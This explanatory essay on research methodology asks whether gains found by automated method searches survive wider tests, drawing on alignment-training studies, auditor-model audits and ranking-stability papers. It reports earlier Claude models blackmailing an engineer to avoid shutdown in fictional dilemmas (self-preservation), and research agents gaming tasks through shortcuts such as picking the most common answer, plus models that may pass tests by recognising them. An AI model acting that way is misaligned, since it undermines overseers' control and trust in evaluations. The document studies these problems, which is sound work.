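The biggest weakness in reasoning from a pass is that the researcher may have carried a shortcut over into the variant without noticing. This happened in the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues. Its mathematics task was to judge proposed solutions, and the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. Suppose a problem has ten solutions, five that give the answer 12 and five that each give a different answer. A program that accepts the solutions ending in 12 and rejects the rest will often do well without checking any mathematics. It also uses neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's knowledge, although the study was about combining the two.

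For the programming task, the researchers collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. The agents learned to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

Wen and colleagues prepared shifted test data for both tasks. The mathematics model was trained on problems from DAPO-Math-17K and tested on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The programming model was trained on easy and medium problems and tested on harder ones. High-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed these tests, though the study gives no separate score for counting answers. The shift changed the problems, but each problem apparently still came with several solutions, which is all that counting requires.

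Whether picking the most common answer is a shortcut depends on the claim. It's a sensible way to choose among many independent solutions to a problem, and "this program finds correct solutions" might be a fair description. Passing the shifted variant doesn't support the claim that the method gets more out of a weak teacher. To test that claim, the researchers could keep one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, so that counting answers wouldn't identify the correct one.

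Passing one variant that tests the leading rival explanation, here that the method relies on a shortcut, supports the method more than passing any number of variants that don't. In the invented example, the belief that the method works stood at 62 percent after the demanding variant. Passing another variant with the same shortcut would raise it only to 66 percent, and no number of such passes could raise it above 67. If the next variant instead removes the shortcut, so that a method relying on it has only a 10 percent chance of passing, a pass raises the belief from 62 to 93 percent.

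### Audits and larger models

A researcher can't use Bayes' rule to work out how often methods that pass a near test also pass a far one. The August 2026 study of alignment failures has some of the best evidence that such methods do pass far tests. As described earlier, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the search had not used. Chen and colleagues then tested one leading method per failure under two wider shifts.

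For one shift, they applied the method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. In six cases the larger model came from the same family, and in four it came from a different one. For instance, they moved the method against power seeking from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. The gain on the held-out benchmark persisted in all ten cases.

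The other shift replaced benchmarks with Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another in conversation. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a description of the failure and wrote a new scenario to provoke it. It then scored the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The audits ran for one, three or five turns. The trained models scored as safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and audit length, and the larger models showed the same pattern.

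These results make it unlikely that the methods won only by fitting the benchmarks' format or exploiting a quirk of one small model. Other explanations remain possible, because the audits were less open-ended than they sound and each targeted the same mechanism as the benchmarks. The jailbreak audit sends a clearly harmful request, so a model that refused everything would probably do well on it, just as it would on a jailbreak benchmark. The judge is instructed not to reward blanket refusal of harmless requests, but the audit would rarely include such requests. Claude models also proposed the methods, ran the audits and judged them, so they may have shared blind spots about what a failure looks like.

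The comparison was a fairly easy test. The audits show that the selected methods were better than no training, and many methods on the leaderboard might have passed the same test.

### From the middle of the leaderboard to the top

Chen and colleagues tested this for two failures, deception and prompt injection. They ranked the methods that had passed the ability checks and improved every benchmark in the search, picked four from different places in the ranking, and audited each 100 times.

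| Model | Deception score | Prompt injection score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. On prompt injection, the middling method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middling method, though the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. The method near the bottom had improved on every deception benchmark, but under audit it was significantly worse than no training.

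So the benchmark scores predicted the audit results only coarsely. They separated poor methods from decent ones but were little help in choosing among the decent ones. In the audits, the winner kept its advantage over the untrained model but lost most of its advantage over the middle of the leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues offer three readings of the flattening and say that their data can't separate them:

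- The benchmarks in the search may have a limit to how much general improvement they can produce. Once a method satisfies them, a higher score need not correspond to anything the audit measures.
- The models may be close to the safest behaviour they can reach, since all were small and each method trained only briefly.
- The returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the benchmark score buys the same improvement and nothing really flattens.

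Different experiments would test each reading. Adding new kinds of benchmark to the search should help if the old ones have reached their limit, and longer training or larger models should help if the models have reached theirs. Auditing a few dozen methods between the middle and the top would show whether the returns are logarithmic. Selection luck may also contribute, because the winner's benchmark score is the highest of roughly 150.

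In another experiment from the study, the benchmark score was again a poor guide to which of two good methods would do better under audit. The researchers ran two searches in which an agent could try a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. For power seeking, the winners of this search and the ordinary search each closed 41 percent of the headroom, but the novel method was far safer under audit. For sycophancy, the novel method closed 34 percent of the headroom, against 23 percent for the ordinary one, but did worse under audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. Each condition had a single run, so the differences may have had nothing to do with novelty.

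### Training close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case in which a near test failed to predict a far one. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers wanted to train this behaviour away, and measured it with three such dilemmas, called honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

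Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent.

They also built a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. No scenario required the AI itself to choose. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the honeypot test as one trained on roughly 85 million tokens of the honeypot data. Someone who looked only at that test would have seen no difference between the datasets except their size. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on data close to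 the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures.

The honeypot test resembled one method's training data much more than the other's, so the same result supports different claims about the two methods. A model trained on thousands of honeypots could pass merely by recognising them. That explanation is much less plausible for a model trained only on giving advice. When judging how far a variant is from the original, a researcher should therefore consider what the method trained on as well as how different the two tests look.

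The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the honeypot scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

### How fast a gain can fade

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the fading of a gain more directly. They represented about 45,000 mathematics problems as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and trained a model on 2,000 problems from one small region. They then compared it with the untrained model on five sets of 80 problems, each further from the training region than the last:

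| Distance from the training problems | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 28.75 | 46.25 | 17.5 |
| Next | 42.50 | 43.25 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 43.75 | 43.75 | 0 |
| Further | 46.25 | 45.00 | −1.25 |
| Furthest | 47.50 | 45.00 | −2.5 |

A change of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, which is well within noise, so the last two rows don't prove the researchers' claim that narrow training does harm. (The score of 43.25 isn't a whole number of problems, so it may be a misprint or an average.) The fall from 17.5 to about zero is more convincing. If 22 percent of problems changed outcome in each set, the standard error of that fall would be about 7 points. Distance may not explain all of the fall, because the nearest problems were also much harder for the untrained model and left more room for improvement.

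The same paper argues that training on hard problems generalises better than training on easy ones, but the gains from training provide little support for this at either of two model sizes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest of five levels averaged 84.13 percent on the other four, a gain of 0.75 points over the untrained model's 83.38. A copy trained on the easiest level averaged 74.0 percent on its other four, a gain of 1.5 points over the untrained model's 72.5. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the easier levels and the second the harder ones. With a 3-billion-parameter model, hard training gained 2.1 points and easy training 1.0.

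They do show how local the improvement was. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on the hardest level, whose problems it had trained on.

### Why rankings travel better than gains

Researchers sometimes defend small evaluations on the grounds that models tend to keep their ranking when the test changes. Image classifiers often do. Every model scored lower on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test, but the order stayed largely the same. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found strong correlations between performance on original and shifted data for many image datasets, with some exceptions, including a dataset of tissue images.

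The record of individual methods is less encouraging. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in one shared setting. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that did help were either minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase the researchers used.

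The two findings are compatible. A ranking usually includes very weak and very strong models, which almost any test will put in the right order, but a method and its baseline are often only a few points apart. Suppose a group of models has abilities with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each benchmark shifts each model's score by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Scores on two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.92. Even so, if two models differ by 2 points on one benchmark, their order reverses on the other 38 percent of the time. If they differ by 20 points, it reverses about once in a thousand times.

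Selection adds to the difference. A search loop chose its winner for beating one particular rival on one particular test, while the models in the ranking were not included for that reason. The winner's gain is therefore more likely to include luck or tuning.

Even rankings have become less stable with language models, because developers train them on different data and some models have in effect been trained for the test. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on the order of a random pair of models about 76 percent of the time.

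The researchers then prepared all 61 models the same way, fine-tuning them on each benchmark's own training examples before the test and keeping the version of each model that did best on separate validation data. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and its average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88 percent of model pairs. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of benchmarks, since the researchers had dropped six that behaved oddly in fine-tuning, for example because many models failed to improve. But a rise this consistent suggests that unequal preparation explains much of the original disagreement.

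A portability check can borrow this idea. If a method's gain disappears on a variant with a new format, the researcher can give the method's model and the baseline's model the same short training on that format and compare them again. If the gain returns, the unfamiliar format was probably hiding it. Training both models on the original setup would probably have removed most of the gain that Lyu traced to answer boxes, because both would have learned to use the box. However, this changes the claim from how well the models perform now to how well they could perform after some training. Zhang and colleagues compared whole models, so their result doesn't show that giving both models the same training would preserve a small gain from one method.

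### A preprint with falling correlations

*AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about AI agents that repair software, appears to measure how prediction weakens as a shift gets wider. Some of these agents read the evaluator's output while choosing between possible repairs, so their rank may depend on which evaluator is used. Hu, Yu and colleagues scored each agent for this instability and tested whether the score predicted how many places the agent moved in later rankings.

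| Shift | Systems | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes within the researchers' own protocol | 20 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| Evaluators built by outside teams | 20 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.88 |
| Systems chosen after the protocol was fixed | 12 | 0.68 | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Other platforms | 28 | 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.81 |

The intervals in the last column come from a standard calculation based on the number of systems. The preprint gives much smaller margins, between 0.04 and 0.07, which look too narrow for so few systems. With the wider intervals, the steady fall from 0.76 to 0.62 could easily be chance. The rows also use different sets of systems, so the type of shift is not the only difference between them.

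Even a real decline would be only indirect evidence about a method's gain over its baseline, because the correlations are between an instability score and movement in a ranking. Hu and colleagues claim only "weak-to-moderate forward transfer". The preprint is a reason to test whether gains fade in a similar way, but its figures are not a sound basis for estimating how fast.

### Filter or false reassurance

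People who favour small checks see them as a cheap way to avoid wasting large runs. People who distrust them worry that a pass will persuade researchers to stop looking. An invented example shows that both can be right about the same check. Suppose that a search produces 100 promising methods, of which 20 really work. The check passes 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones:

| | Before the check | Pass |
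|---|---|---|
| Methods that work | 20 | 16 |
| Methods that don't | 80 | 24 |
| Share that work | 20% | 40% |

The check saves the researcher 60 large runs but discards four good methods, which is an excellent trade if the runs take a lot of compute. It also doubles the share of good methods among those that remain. But three out of five methods that pass don't work, so passing doesn't prove that a method works.

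The harm from a false pass depends on what happens next. When the method is a faster training recipe, the large run will show whether it is faster, so a false pass wastes one run. With alignment training, the next step may be to release the model, and its users may never learn that it would misbehave in an unusual situation. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on data similar to a test lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour without lowering misbehaviour much in general, so the test becomes worse at detecting the problem than it would have been without that training.

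This is a good reason not to use a small check as the last test, but a much weaker reason not to use it as the first. The August study's leaderboard also supports using small checks early and other tests later, since choosing between the methods above the middle would have required audits or a test closer to the intended use.

### A ladder of claims

Each wider shift permits a broader claim. The rungs below run roughly from narrow to wide:

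| What the gain survived | Claim it permits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds on the same items | The win was not a single lucky run. | Anything all the runs had in common |
| Fresh items from the same source | The gain holds for items of this kind. | Patterns that run through the whole source |
| A near variant with one property changed | The gain does not depend on that property, within the range tested. | The other properties |
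| Several variants from independent sources | The method helps with this type of problem. | Shortcuts that such tests tend to share |
| An open-ended test with a different scorer | The improvement goes beyond the benchmarks' own cases and scoring. | Situations the testers did not think of |
| Other model families and larger sizes | The method works on models in this range. | Models outside the range |
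| The intended use at full size | The method works in this use. | Other uses, and later changes to this one |

Surviving a large shift doesn't guarantee that a method will survive smaller ones. A method can keep its gain on a larger model because both models share the same weakness, but fail when the scorer changes. The prompt-injection method from the single-benchmark search by Chen and colleagues would seem more or less portable depending on which unseen benchmark the researcher tried.

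The range of conditions a claim covers matters as much as the claim's strength. Passing on a 14-billion-parameter model doesn't show that a method would pass on a production model. One of the methods from the weak-to-strong study showed no clear gain when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

The winning methods in the August study have passed tests on most of the rungs below the last, though with only one held-out benchmark per failure. They have not reached the last rung, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would often undergo before release. The results support the claim that, compared with leaving the models untrained, these methods reduce ten known failures in open models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, as measured by benchmarks and audits by another AI model.
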